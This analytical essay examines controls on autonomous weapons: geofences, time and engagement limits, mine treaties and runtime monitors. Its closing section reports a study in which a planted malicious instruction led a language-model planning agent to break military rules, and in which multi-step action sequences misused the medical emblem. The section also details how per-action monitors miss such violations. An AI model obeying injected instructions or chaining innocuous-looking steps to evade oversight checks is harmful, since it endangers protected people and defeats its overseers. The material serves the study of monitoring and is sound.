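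The software should therefore widen the margin as the estimated error grows, and the weapon should stop attacking long before the margin fills the area. Holding fire is a more reliable fallback than flying home, because only flying home requires the weapon to determine its position. However, an enemy can exploit holding fire by jamming, as with a lost radio link.

### Why the area affects identification

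The boundary also determines what the weapon is likely to meet. Suppose the recognition software flags 95% of the launchers it sees and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. The whole plateau, with its road and villages, contains 200 vehicles, and two of them are launchers. On average the software will flag 1.9 launchers and about four other vehicles. The probability that a "launcher" alert is right is:

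(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 32%

The aircraft could fire most of its missiles at fuel tankers and buses.

If the commander leaves the road and villages out of the attack area, perhaps two launchers and two other vehicles remain. One vehicle in two is now a launcher, and the same calculation gives:

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 98%

Far fewer vehicles are left for the software to confuse with a launcher, even though the software is no better than before. This is a strong argument for small, well-chosen areas, but it depends on the commander knowing roughly which vehicles are where, and on the enemy leaving them there. If the launchers' crews learn where the boundary is, they can move onto the road. The commander would then need another method of attack, such as a missile that a person aims at a particular launcher.

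The software's error rates can also change from place to place. In the tests described in Bruun's scenario, Alpha-100 recognises targets with 85% accuracy in open surroundings and clear weather, but only 65% in cluttered surroundings. These figures do not separate missed tanks from false alarms. Suppose each figure applied equally to both, so that at 65% accuracy the software flagged 65% of tanks and 35% of other vehicles. Then 85% of alerts would be correct in open ground where half the vehicles were tanks, but less than 2% would be correct in cluttered surroundings where one vehicle in 100 was a tank.

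### Disagreement over use near civilians

In January 2024 SIPRI brought about twenty experts, including military lawyers, government advisers and academics, to Stockholm to assess Alpha-100 and other imaginary weapons. In the basic scenario, Alpha-100 has no radio link and attacks tanks in a combat zone where nobody has seen civilians since the war began. Most participants tolerated this use, largely because a tank was likely to remain a lawful target throughout the attack.

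In another scenario, an army sends an improved version of the munition to attack tanks in the countryside between two villages. Its machine-learned recognition is 95% accurate in controlled tests, and it deactivates itself if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of the target. Across the scenarios, participants wanted much stricter controls wherever civilians might be present, and they disagreed about whether to allow the weapons there at all.

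Opponents of using autonomous weapons where civilians move about doubted that users could judge proportionality there in advance. Many thought such use permissible only if a person supervised the weapon in real time and could intervene. Some accepted that lawful uses might exist in theory but thought the general risk of excessive harm outweighed them.

Others preferred smaller areas and shorter missions to a ban. They also suggested allowing attacks on high-value targets, for which the proportionality rule permits more incidental harm. This is a fairly weak argument for launching without supervision, since a more valuable target doesn't make it easier to estimate how many people will be near it. Bruun also reports an American argument that a ban could endanger civilians, because an accurate autonomous weapon with a small warhead may do less harm than the alternatives when an army defends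 a populated area.

Both sides agreed that users must be reasonably certain the surroundings will not change materially after activation. Most participants also had serious doubts about any scenario with more than one source of unpredictability, such as machine-learned recognition, a target whose legal status can change, or the possible presence of civilians. The scenario with the improved munition between the villages has two of these. Most participants were IHL lawyers, and Bruun does not count opinions on use near civilians, so the exercise is better evidence of what experts argue than of how many hold each view.

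### Open sea, an evacuated front line and a city

An area limit can do much to protect civilians on the open sea, where there may be few vessels and stray fragments mostly fall into the water. A navy can also declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships to stay out, as Boulanin and colleagues suggest. But a boundary across a shipping lane may enclose many merchant ships, and the law still protects a fishing boat whose crew missed the warning. If satellite navigation fails, the weapon cannot use a camera to correct its position, because the open sea has no landmarks.

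An evacuated front line has fewer civilians than usual, but some people refuse to leave and others come back for their animals or belongings. In one of SIPRI's scenarios, the target area is a highway that civilians normally use, although surveillance drones have seen none there since the fighting began. These observations are better evidence of past traffic than of whether a family will try to escape along the road tonight. Boulanin and colleagues propose barriers and warning signs on land, which an army can hardly put up in territory the enemy holds. The front may also move, so a target area that enclosed only enemy positions at dawn could contain the commander's own troops by noon.

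In a city, the 335-metre margin is longer than many blocks, so an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second can't keep to one street. A small drone that can hover, flying at ten metres per second with one second of delay, ten metres of braking and 30 metres of position error, needs a margin of 50 metres, which is still wider than most streets. Tall buildings can increase the position error by reflecting satellite signals. People also live above and beside many possible targets, so even a perfect geofence would enclose them. Boulanin and colleagues think that populated areas need additional human control measures.

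Air defence is a partial exception. A gun that protects a city from rockets attacks them in the sky, where there are few civilian objects if the authorities have closed the airspace. But shells and wreckage fall on the streets below, and the commander has to weigh that danger against the harm the rockets would do if nobody stopped them.

### People who enter the area

Critics can object that a geofence controls only the weapon's position, so people can still enter the area. A family might drive in and park beside a tank even if the geofence works perfectly. On this view, a government's promise of a tight geofence is not enough to protect the family, because someone must also notice that they have arrived.

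Defenders can reply that an area limit must be combined with limits on time and targets. Cooper gives the example of bridges, which may become lawful targets because enemy forces are about to cross them. She would authorise the weapon to attack bridges only within a set area and period, so that it does not strike one far from any fighting or after the enemy has gone. Some participants in SIPRI's exercise reasoned that strict limits on area and duration could compensate for less predictable targets or software.

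This reply greatly reduces the problem. If Alpha-100 may attack only tanks, and only for twenty minutes, a family that drives into the area is in much less danger than if it could attack any large vehicle for six hours. But a family beside a tank is still at risk, because Alpha-100 cannot recognise people. Its three-metre blast radius helps. Cooper's rule that a weapon must cancel its attack when people appear nearby would also help if Alpha-100 had sensors that could detect them, but even those sensors might miss people under a roof or a tree.

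The commander therefore needs to know who is outside the area as well as who is in it. The participants in SIPRI's exercise wanted users to have reliable information about civilian movements well beyond the target area. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 20 kilometres in twenty minutes. To know who might drive into a five-kilometre-wide circle in that time, the commander's staff may have to watch the roads across about 1,600 square kilometres, roughly 80 times the circle's area.

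## Limits on how long and how often the weapon may attack

Even inside a well-drawn boundary, the commander's permission to attack has to expire, because the facts behind her legal judgement go out of date, some faster than others. The road across the plateau will be in the same place next year, but a crew can move its launcher within the hour, and a bus may pass at any minute.

In their joint study for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues consider it fundamental to an attack's lawfulness that the user's assumptions remain valid. They point out that the facts can change between programming and activation, and between activation and strike.

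### Four kinds of time limit

Suppose the commander sees images of the plateau at 05:00 and approves the six-hour search at 06:00. Her approval is valid until noon, but fog delays the launch until 10:00.

The mission duration is how long the aircraft may search and attack once it has started. A six-hour mission that starts at 10:00 would end at 16:00. The validity of the authorisation is how long the commander's permission lasts, and hers ends at noon. If her staff programmed only the mission duration, the aircraft could go on attacking for four hours after her permission ended.

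The time between the human decision and the strike can be much longer than the mission. If the aircraft fires at 11:50, it has been flying for less than two hours, but the commander made her decision almost six hours earlier, using images that are now almost seven hours old.

The fourth limit is the time until the munition disables itself. Without this limit, a missile that lands in soft ground and fails to explode could kill a farmer the following spring, long after the aircraft has landed and the authorisation has expired.

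A time limit is easier to enforce than a boundary. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than half a second in six hours, whereas the position estimate in the earlier example was wrong by almost two kilometres after ten minutes without satellite signals. The clock should not take its time from satellites during the flight, because an enemy who can fake their signals might set the clock back. It also has to keep counting if the computer restarts, or a restart would give the aircraft another six hours. Missiles should have to hit before the limit, so the last launch must allow for their flight time. A missile that travels eight kilometres at 250 metres per second takes 32 seconds, so it has to be launched at least that long before noon.

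### How the risk grows with time

Suppose the attack area is empty of civilian vehicles at the start, and they then enter at random at an average of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. The chance that at least one enters during the mission is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

| Time | Expected vehicles | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 hours | 0.4 | 33% |
| 6 hours | 1.2 | 70% |

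If the aircraft misidentifies and attacks 5% of these vehicles, the expected number of unintended engagements in six hours is 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06. A commander might accept that for one mission, but a hundred such missions would cause about six unintended engagements, and the chance of having none is only about one in 400. Someone therefore has to judge the risk of the whole campaign as well as that of each mission.

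The calculation assumes that traffic is equally heavy all day, that vehicles arrive independently, that the aircraft assesses each vehicle once, and that it has enough missiles. The calculation also assumes that the hundred aircraft search separate areas with similar traffic.

Real traffic often comes in groups, especially when people are fleeing. If the same number of vehicles arrived in convoys of five, the weapon's chance of meeting any in six hours would fall from 70% to 21%. The expected number of unintended engagements would still be 0.06, but several might happen within minutes of each other.

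It may be too optimistic to assume a single assessment. If the aircraft passes over a parked tractor ten times, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the chance that it attacks the tractor at least once is 40%. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the tractor looks much the same on every pass, but changes in light and viewing angle give the software new chances to make a mistake.

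Dividing the search into shorter missions helps if someone checks the area before each one and refuses to launch when traffic is approaching. Shorter missions do not reduce the risk by themselves, because twenty-four 15-minute missions expose civilian vehicles to the aircraft for as long as one six-hour mission.

### Caps on the number of engagements

The commander can also limit how many targets the aircraft may attack. For the ordinary errors in this example, a cap of one engagement lowers the expected number of unintended engagements only from 0.06 to about 0.058, because the aircraft would very rarely make two without the cap.

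A cap helps much more when a fault makes the 5% figure wrong. Suppose a software update causes all hundred aircraft to treat every civilian vehicle as a launcher. Together, they would encounter about 120 vehicles in six hours and attack nearly all of them. With a cap of one engagement per aircraft, they would attack about 70, since 70% of the aircraft would encounter at least one vehicle. With a cap of ten for the whole fleet, they would attack ten.

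A fleet-wide cap is hard to enforce under jamming because the aircraft have to share a count of attacks. The commander could instead launch ten at a time, allow each one engagement, and examine the results before launching more. A faulty first batch would attack about seven civilian vehicles before anyone could notice, which is still terrible but far better than attacking 120.

The cap has to count attacks on real launchers as well as mistaken ones, because the aircraft cannot distinguish between them. An enemy can exploit this with decoys, since a plywood launcher could use up an aircraft's only engagement. The commander's staff also need to decide whether a second missile at the same vehicle counts as a new engagement, because if it does not, the cap limits the number of targets but not the number of explosions.

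### Mines and cluster munitions

States have already agreed on numerical limits for mines, which also attack without a person choosing the victim at the time. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is the part of the CCW that covers mines and booby-traps on land. Its strictest time limits apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Manufacturers must design these so that at least 90% of activated mines self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

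If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, but no more than ten should still work after four months. If 1,000 do fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable 99% of them. As with the two locks on a fuze, designers can multiply the failure rates of the self-destruct mechanism and the back-up to show that the mines meet the four-month limit only if the failures are independent.

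Self-destruction blows up the mine, while self-deactivation makes it inoperable by exhausting a component it needs, usually a battery. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, so deminers have to treat it with caution.

The Protocol allows more time where soldiers keep civilians away. An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand that have neither mechanism if it marks, fences and monitors the area. It must also either clear the mines before abandoning the area or hand the area to another state's forces that accept these duties. For mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, the army may omit the fence and markings for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out.

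The limits are looser for anti-vehicle mines that an army scatters from a distance, because no set number of days applies. "To the extent feasible", each mine needs a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up, so that it stops working when it no longer serves its military purpose.

The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* came into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to its treaty record. A state could postpone the self-destruct and self-deactivation requirements for older mines for up to nine years. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

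The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each submunition has a design that lets it detect and engage a single target object.
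4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The CBU-105 fails the first condition because it has 40 submunitions. The condition effectively caps each munition at nine engagements, although an army can still fire many munitions. Under the third condition, a sensor's ability to find its own target counts as a safeguard, because the convention mainly addresses weapons that scatter explosives over a whole area, but critics of autonomous weapons worry about this same ability.

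### Why self-destruct mechanisms can fail

The exemption in the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* sets no maximum failure rate, unlike Amended Protocol II. The Protocol's figures are design and construction requirements, so they don't show how many mines fail in use. According to the convention's preamble, remnants, including unexploded submunitions, kill or maim civilians and can do severe harm for years. That harm is a good reason to want a self-destruct mechanism, but it doesn't show how well such mechanisms work.

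If a mechanism failed more often in the field than its design figure, many more live mines would remain. If 30% of the 10,000 scattered mines failed to self-destruct, instead of 10%, about 3,000 would remain after a month. Even if the back-up still disabled 99% of those, 30 mines would work after four months, three times the number allowed.

Soft soil, trees, damage on landing and long storage can make a self-destruct mechanism less reliable than it was on a test range. In some designs, the self-destruct timer starts only when the fuze arms, so a fuze that fails to arm also disables the timer. An army therefore needs to record where its munitions fell. Amended Protocol II requires such records for scattered mines, along with the mines' number, type and self-destruction times.

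### Draft paragraph III.7D

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS refers to similar mechanisms but contains no figures. In paragraph III.7D, the group asks states to make timely deactivation possible "and/or" to build in a mechanism for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The words "and/or" let a state comply by giving an aircraft only a stop command or only a timer. But jamming could block the stop command, and if the aircraft had a timer but no radio link, nobody could stop it if the two sides agreed to a ceasefire. A weapon needs both features to deal with both problems.

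"Timely" is also vague. It could mean before the next strike, possibly within seconds, or only before the weapon endangers civilians returning after the battle. The paragraph also sets no deadline for the automatic mechanisms. A battery that died two days after a six-hour search was meant to end would be a self-deactivation mechanism, but it would not end the search on time.

Different mechanisms affect different people. If the aircraft destroys itself over a village, the wreckage may hurt someone below. If it lands and disables itself, the enemy may capture it. The commander's staff could program it to fly to an empty area first, but this works only if it can still determine its position.

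Besides the limits on duration and engagements in paragraph III.7B of the draft, states should ensure under III.7C that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. The aircraft therefore should not extend its own deadline from noon to 14:00, even if it finds signs of a launcher. Whether a two-minute extension is significant is more debatable, and a rule against any extension would be easier to test.

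### Clock limits and condition limits

A time limit expires whether or not anything on the plateau has changed. The commander could instead have her authorisation end when a specified condition occurs, such as a vehicle entering by road, dust obscuring the camera, or an increase in the number of people in a village. This fits the legal problem better, because a bus can arrive three minutes into a mission, while an empty salt flat can stay empty all day.

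A rule that ended the mission when the first civilian vehicle arrived would allow, on average, five hours of searching on a road with 0.2 civilian vehicles an hour, but six minutes on a road with ten. An enemy who learnt of the rule could end any search by sending a car.

The main weakness of a condition limit is that the weapon has to detect the change. Suppose the aircraft recognises 80% of arriving civilian vehicles and ends its mission in time to spare them. If these detections are independent of its targeting errors, the expected number of unintended engagements in six hours falls from 0.06 to 0.012 or less. But if the same software identifies both launchers and civilian vehicles, it will fail to recognise as civilian the vehicles it mistakes for launchers, and the condition will prevent hardly any of the mistaken attacks.

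A separate motion sensor that reacts to every vehicle would avoid this problem, although it would also end the mission when a launcher drove in. No sensor on the aircraft will detect a ceasefire agreement. It therefore makes sense to use the clock as an outer limit, so that the authorisation still expires if the sensors miss something, and to let any of the conditions end it sooner.

Boulanin and colleagues would not consider these limits enough where there is a clear risk that the scene will change. They argue that users need to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in all but the most static and predictable surroundings. Their position would rule out the six-hour search without a link, even with a good set of conditions, and the 70% chance of a civilian arrival is a strong argument for it.

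### When does an attack begin and end?

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", so it matters legally whether a long search counts as one attack or several. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence, but doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends. Suppose the aircraft takes off at 06:00, reaches the plateau at 06:20, and fires at vehicles at 09:00 and 11:30.

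Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack starts when someone activates the weapon. From then on, any person or object inside the area that fits the target profile is "directly endangered", even if the sensors have not detected it yet. They take this phrase from a 1982 survey in which military lawyers generally felt that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person.

In a later SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac explore another route to a similar answer. Amended Protocol II applies its ban on indiscriminate use to any "placement" of a mine, and the closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is probably its activation. They mention a possible exception for weapons activated outside the area of operation. Under that exception, the attack on the plateau would begin at 06:20, when the aircraft starts to search.

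The United States suggested a narrower view in a 2019 paper quoted in the SIPRI study. It argued that merely activating a weapon system might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. On this view, the aircraft could circle for almost three hours before any attack began, and the shots at 09:00 and 11:30 could be two attacks or parts of one.

A late starting point may give the commander less freedom than it seems to. If each shot is a separate attack, each needs its own legal judgement. Nobody is watching at 09:00 or 11:30, so she would have to argue that her decision at dawn covered both shots. An early starting point makes that argument easier, because her decision and the strikes belong to the same attack. Her duty to cancel the attack if circumstances change also then begins as soon as the search does.

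A broad definition of "attack" could also conceal an excessive strike. Suppose planners expect the aircraft to destroy three launchers in open country and a fourth beside a clinic, where the explosion would kill five patients. If they assess the mission as a whole, they weigh the five deaths against the advantage of destroying all four launchers, rather than just the one beside the clinic. Planners should therefore assess the worst expected strike separately, even if lawyers treat the mission as a single attack.

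It is just as unclear when an attack ends. It could end when the weapon stops searching, runs out of munitions or deactivates. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac add that users might suspend an attack and resume it later. A new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, but a resumed one may not. If the commander recalls the aircraft at 10:00 and sends it back at 14:00 with a different target profile, treating this as the same attack would let her rely on an assessment of different targets made at least four hours earlier. It would be safer to require a new assessment after any change of target profile, area or deadline.

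States have said little about how long before an attack a human judgement may be made. In 2020 the expert group's chair noted that human control or judgement had to be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. Most participants thought the permissible gap depended on the surroundings. Others argue that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians requires judgement throughout the operation, while opponents reply that only feasible precautions are required.

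The commander can avoid part of this dispute by limiting the age of the information behind each strike. For example, she could forbid any strike more than 30 minutes after someone last checked the area. That rule would work the same way whether the attack began at take-off, on arrival or with the first shot.

### Weapons whose purpose is to wait

Armed forces can object that short limits prevent persistent defence. A base needs as much protection from rockets on the fortieth night as on the first. A radar crew who knew that a Harpy would expire after 15 minutes could evade it by switching off their radar for 16 minutes.

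This is a good objection to a uniform limit. The longest acceptable mission depends on what the weapon is likely to meet and how often it makes mistakes:

longest mission = acceptable unintended engagements ÷ (civilian arrivals per hour × error rate)

If the commander accepts an average of one unintended engagement in 1,000 missions, the time limit for the plateau is 0.001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.1 hours, or six minutes. In closed airspace where only 0.002 civilian aircraft arrive per hour, the same error rate would allow ten hours. A general limit of 15 minutes would be too long for the plateau and needlessly short for the closed airspace. The formula doesn't cover other changes, such as a surrender, and its result is only as accurate as the estimate of civilian traffic.

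The objection is much weaker if people can renew the authorisation. Every half hour, a ship's crew could check the air and sea around them and confirm that Phalanx should stay in automatic mode. The system should warn them well before the deadline so that protection does not lapse in the middle of a raid. Over a long voyage the renewals may become a habit, but each one still gives the crew a chance to notice that something has changed.

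An army cannot renew the time limit for an aircraft without a radio link, so a short limit is a military disadvantage. Covering the plateau for six hours with 15-minute missions would take 24 launches, and the enemy might move its launchers between missions. One possible compromise comes from the rules on mines, which allow long-lasting mines where soldiers fence and watch the ground. If an army could keep civilians off the plateau all morning, a six-hour search would be much easier to justify. But it can rarely do that in territory the enemy controls, where it has most reason to send the aircraft.

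## Enforcing rules while the weapon operates

A boundary, a deadline or a cap on engagements protects people only if some component enforces it during the attack. Engineers can give this job to a runtime monitor separate from the targeting software. A monitor can enforce some rules very well but others hardly at all.

### Checking, monitoring and enforcement

Suppose the aircraft over the plateau must not strike within 210 metres of a village. Before the mission, engineers can run its targeting software through thousands of simulated flights and look for strikes that break this rule. They may find faults in time to fix them, but only faults that appear in the conditions they simulated.

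During the mission, a monitor can compare each proposed strike with the boundary around the village. If it only records a breach or sounds an alarm, the aircraft still fires unless an operator steps in. An enforcing monitor blocks the strike or replaces it with another action. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between monitors that observe a system and "enforcers" that change what it does.

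Enforcement can stop a bad strike whether the cause is a coding error, odd lighting or a situation nobody simulated. Engineers still have to check the monitor before use, but that is a much smaller job. A test of whether a point lies inside a polygon takes a few dozen lines of code, and a reviewer can examine every line, which is impossible with the millions of parameters in a recognition network.

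Blocking a shot is usually enough, because the aircraft can hold fire. But when the monitor blocks a manoeuvre, such as a left turn, the aircraft is still moving at 50 metres per second towards whatever is ahead, so the monitor must substitute a safe manoeuvre.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance is an architecture that provides this replacement. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, Simplex, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could test new control software without risking the machine it controlled. Simplex pairs a capable but not fully verified controller with a simpler, fully verified one. Sha later pointed to the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight control software had a back-up based on the older control laws of the 747.

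For the aircraft over the plateau, the sequence would be:

1. The unproven controller proposes an action, such as a turn towards a warm object near the boundary.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and predicts where the action would take it before the next check.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there, a switch lets the action through.
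4. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback controller, which flies a plain level turn towards the middle of the area.
5. Once the aircraft is well inside the area, the switch may return control to the unproven controller.

The distance for returning control should be larger than the distance for taking it away. Otherwise, control could pass back and forth several times a second at the edge.

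The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the sensors that supply them with data, not on the unproven controller. That controller can therefore be a neural network that no engineer understands, or one that learned by trial and error.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned this approach into a standard practice for aircraft, whose 2021 edition is F3269-21. It adds a component that checks incoming sensor data, and it allows for several recovery functions. An aircraft might have one that climbs away from a hillside and another that turns away from a boundary. Designers must decide which takes priority when both limits are close, because a climb and a tight turn draw on the same engine power. F3269-21 covers only flight safety, so an aircraft that complies with it could still attack a school.

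### Switching in time

The monitor has to act while the aircraft is still within its limits, because afterwards it may be too late. Call the set of all states within the limits S. Some of these are already hopeless, such as being ten metres from the boundary at full speed. Let R be the part of S from which the fallback can keep the aircraft within the limits from then on. If the aircraft is in state x and the controller proposes action a, the switch may let the action through only if:

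next state(x, a, w) is in R, for every disturbance w that the designers allow for

Disturbances include wind, sensor error and delay. The aircraft must also stay within S between checks. If it starts in R, it always stays there, because the fallback and every action the switch allows keep it in R.

Suppose, for example, that the aircraft must land at its own airfield with five minutes of fuel to spare. It has fuel for 50 minutes, and the flight home takes 40. If it circles at its present distance, it can search for another five minutes. If it flies directly away from the airfield, each minute uses a minute of fuel and adds a minute to the return, so it must turn back after two and a half minutes. If the designers allow for a headwind that could lengthen the return to 45 minutes, it must turn back now. The fuel gauge would not indicate an emergency in any of these cases.

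Rules are harder to enforce during an attack because the attack soon becomes irreversible. Before launch, the weapon can fall back on holding fire, but once it is diving at a target it has to turn away, which takes time. Suppose a loitering munition dives at 50 metres per second, needs three seconds to turn away, and has a monitor that checks the rules twice a second. The last useful check may come 3.5 seconds before impact, when the munition is 175 metres away. The monitor cannot protect anyone who arrives after that check.

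To meet the condition for switching in time, the monitor therefore has to allow for people moving. If nobody may be within 50 metres at impact, the distance to require at the last check is:

50 metres + 3.5 seconds × the fastest approach

This is 67.5 metres for someone running at five metres per second and 102.5 metres for a car travelling at 15 metres per second. If the munition's camera can't detect a car at that distance from the target, for instance because a wall hides the road, no switch can guarantee that the munition will comply with the rule.

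De Sanctis and colleagues divide a system's states in a similar way, into those where no rule calls for action, those where the system's behaviour may be unacceptable but a sequence of actions can still correct it, and those where no correction is possible. If a child runs up to the target five seconds before impact, the munition is in a correctable state, but two seconds before impact it is not. Their enforcer intervenes once the system has entered a correctable state. Waiting until then is acceptable for a robot that must not start an exercise class in an overheated room, but a weapon's monitor may have time for only one or two more checks.

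Holding fire isn't always a safe fallback, either. If Phalanx holds fire because an incoming object might be a friendly aircraft, but the object is a missile, the ship's crew may die. No fallback satisfies both the rule against hitting friendly forces and the duty to protect the crew, so someone has to decide in advance which error is worse.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the first full design of this kind for weapons, in work that the US Army funded from 2006. He called its central component an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out.

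The governor uses two kinds of rules. Prohibitions come from IHL and the rules of engagement, for example a ban on attacking cemeteries. Obligations come from the mission orders, for example an order to destroy launchers on the plateau. It permits force only under this condition:

force permitted = (at least one rule requires it) and (no rule forbids it)

If the weapon finds a launcher in open country, the governor permits the attack because an order requires it and nothing forbids it. If the launcher is in a cemetery, the governor withholds permission because a prohibition overrides the order. If the weapon finds a tractor in open country, the governor also withholds permission, because no rule requires the attack, even if no rule mentions tractors. The main advantage of this design is that it doesn't need a complete list of everything the weapon should spare, as it would if the weapon could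 attack whatever its rules did not forbid.

After these tests, the governor searched for a weapon and a release point that would do less damage to the surroundings. It compared the estimated harm with a maximum that people had set for a target of that military importance. Arkin also designed a component that would progressively withdraw weapons from use after strikes that did more harm than predicted, and another that would require the operator to accept responsibility explicitly. The operator could override the governor, including when it blocked a strike. This weakens the guarantee considerably, because a commander in a hurry could treat the block as advice.

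Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked it from firing. The scenario resembled a 2006 incident in which American forces photographed a Taliban funeral from a drone and decided not to attack. In other runs, the governor selected a weapon and release point that kept the estimated damage within the limit, then allowed the attack.

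The simulator gave the prototype the correct identity and position of the people and buildings, so the prototype only had to apply rules to those facts. It did not have to tell fighters from mourners in a camera image, recognise surrender or cope with an enemy trying to deceive it. Critics such as Noel Sharkey objected that these are the hard parts of the problem, and the simulations are no evidence against that objection.

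Arkin's best reply is that a machine can take the risk of waiting. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching man has a rifle or a spade may shoot out of fear, but an uncrewed aircraft that wrongly holds fire risks only equipment. This is a good reason to set a cautious threshold for firing, though the threshold doesn't help if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

### One monitor, six checks

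Suppose the commander fits the aircraft over the plateau with a monitor based on Arkin's condition. It permits a shot only if the shot passes six checks:

- The target is inside the attack area.
- The missile will hit before noon.
- The recognition software classifies the target as a launcher with a score of at least 90 out of 100.
- The camera and the no-strike list reveal no person, clinic or other protected object within 150 metres of the target.
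- The aircraft has made fewer than two engagements.
- The operator has renewed the authorisation within the last 30 minutes.

The aircraft proposes three shots during the morning.

| Check | 07:10: launcher in open country | 09:25: launcher beside a clinic tent | 10:40: civilian water truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Target type | Pass, score 96 | Pass, score 97 | Pass, score 94 |
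| Protected objects | Pass, nearest at 900 m | Fail, tent at 90 m | Pass, none detected |
| Engagements left | Pass, two left | Pass, one left | Pass, one left |
| Authorisation | Pass, renewed at 07:00 | Fail, last renewed at 08:50 | Pass, renewed at 10:30 |
| Result | Fires | Holds fire | Fires |

At 09:25, the camera has recognised the red cross on the tent, and enemy jamming has stopped the operator from renewing the authorisation. Either is enough to block the shot. If the medics had not marked the tent, only the jamming would have saved the patients.

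At 10:40, the aircraft kills the driver of a truck that is carrying a long water tank. The recognition software has labelled the truck a launcher, and the monitor treats that label as correct. The check for protected objects doesn't count the driver because it covers only the target's surroundings. If it included the target, it would block every attack on a launcher with a crew. The monitor has applied all its rules correctly, and its log will contain six passes.

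Errors in the recognition software can defeat the checks on target type and protected objects, but not the checks on area, time, engagements and authorisation, which don't depend on recognition. Engineers could add a second sensor, such as a radar that detects the launcher's metal rails. If the camera software wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles and the radar wrongly confirms 10% of those, only 0.2% of other vehicles would pass both. But if the radar also misses a tenth of real launchers, the share that the aircraft can attack falls from 95% to about 86%. The radar will prevent fewer false identifications if both sensors tend to mistake the same vehicles for launchers, for example because water trucks have metal rails too.

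Every additional check also blocks some lawful attacks. If each of the six checks wrongly blocks 2% of lawful attacks, and the errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Commanders who lose that many lawful attacks will want to loosen the checks, and they will probably start with the one that blocks most often, even if it protects clinics.

### Violations spread over several actions

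All six checks apply to one shot at a time, so they can miss harm that depends on an earlier shot. Suppose the aircraft destroys a launcher and, twenty minutes later, selects as its next target a vehicle that has stopped beside the wreck. Both shots might pass every check, even though the vehicle may have brought people to help the wounded. A monitor that records earlier strikes could block another at the same place for an hour.

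Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a monitor for rules of this kind. It supervises software agents that plan casualty evacuation and military supply, and the researchers stress that these agents do not connect sensors to weapons. In their main example, an agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo list's free text, and then sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible by itself, but the full sequence misuses the medical emblem.

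The monitor applies each proposed action to a copy of the mission's data, then checks where things would be, what happened earlier and in what order, and what the written text means. If the result breaks a rule, the monitor discards the copy and the action never takes effect.

For each mission, the researchers first wrote nine sequences of actions that would break a rule. Without a monitor, all nine succeeded. With only one of the monitor's three kinds of check, seven succeeded, and the best pair of checks let three through. With all three and a strict setting, none succeeded, and the monitor blocked none of nine legitimate sequences. A simpler filter that checked each action in isolation missed six of the nine violations and blocked three of the nine legitimate sequences.

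With only nine cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that gets past the full monitor runs from zero to about 30%. The researchers then generated 400 random variations for each mission, and the monitor again missed no violations, which lowers the upper end of the interval to 1.8%. But all the variations came from seven patterns that the researchers had devised, so the result provides little evidence about patterns they did not think of.

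The researchers also ran 400 simulated evacuations with a planner whose script did not include the rules. It broke them in 77% of the missions without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor reduced completed missions from 100% to 85%. Of the 308 missions in which it refused an action, 248 reached a lawful outcome after the planner tried another action, and the other 60 had no lawful option. The 77% depends on how often the researchers made the fastest hospital an unlawful choice, so it doesn't show how often a real planner would break the rules.

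The test with an actual language model was much smaller, with 12 missions in each condition. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction, the model broke a rule in six missions without the monitor and in none with it. If the monitor had made no difference, the chance of all six falling in the unmonitored group would have been about 0.7%, so this is fairly good evidence that the monitor worked. However, the confidence interval for the rate of rule-breaking with the monitor extends to 24%. The monitor also refused an average of 4.6 actions per mission when there was no malicious instruction, which suggests it could be quite a nuisance in ordinary use.

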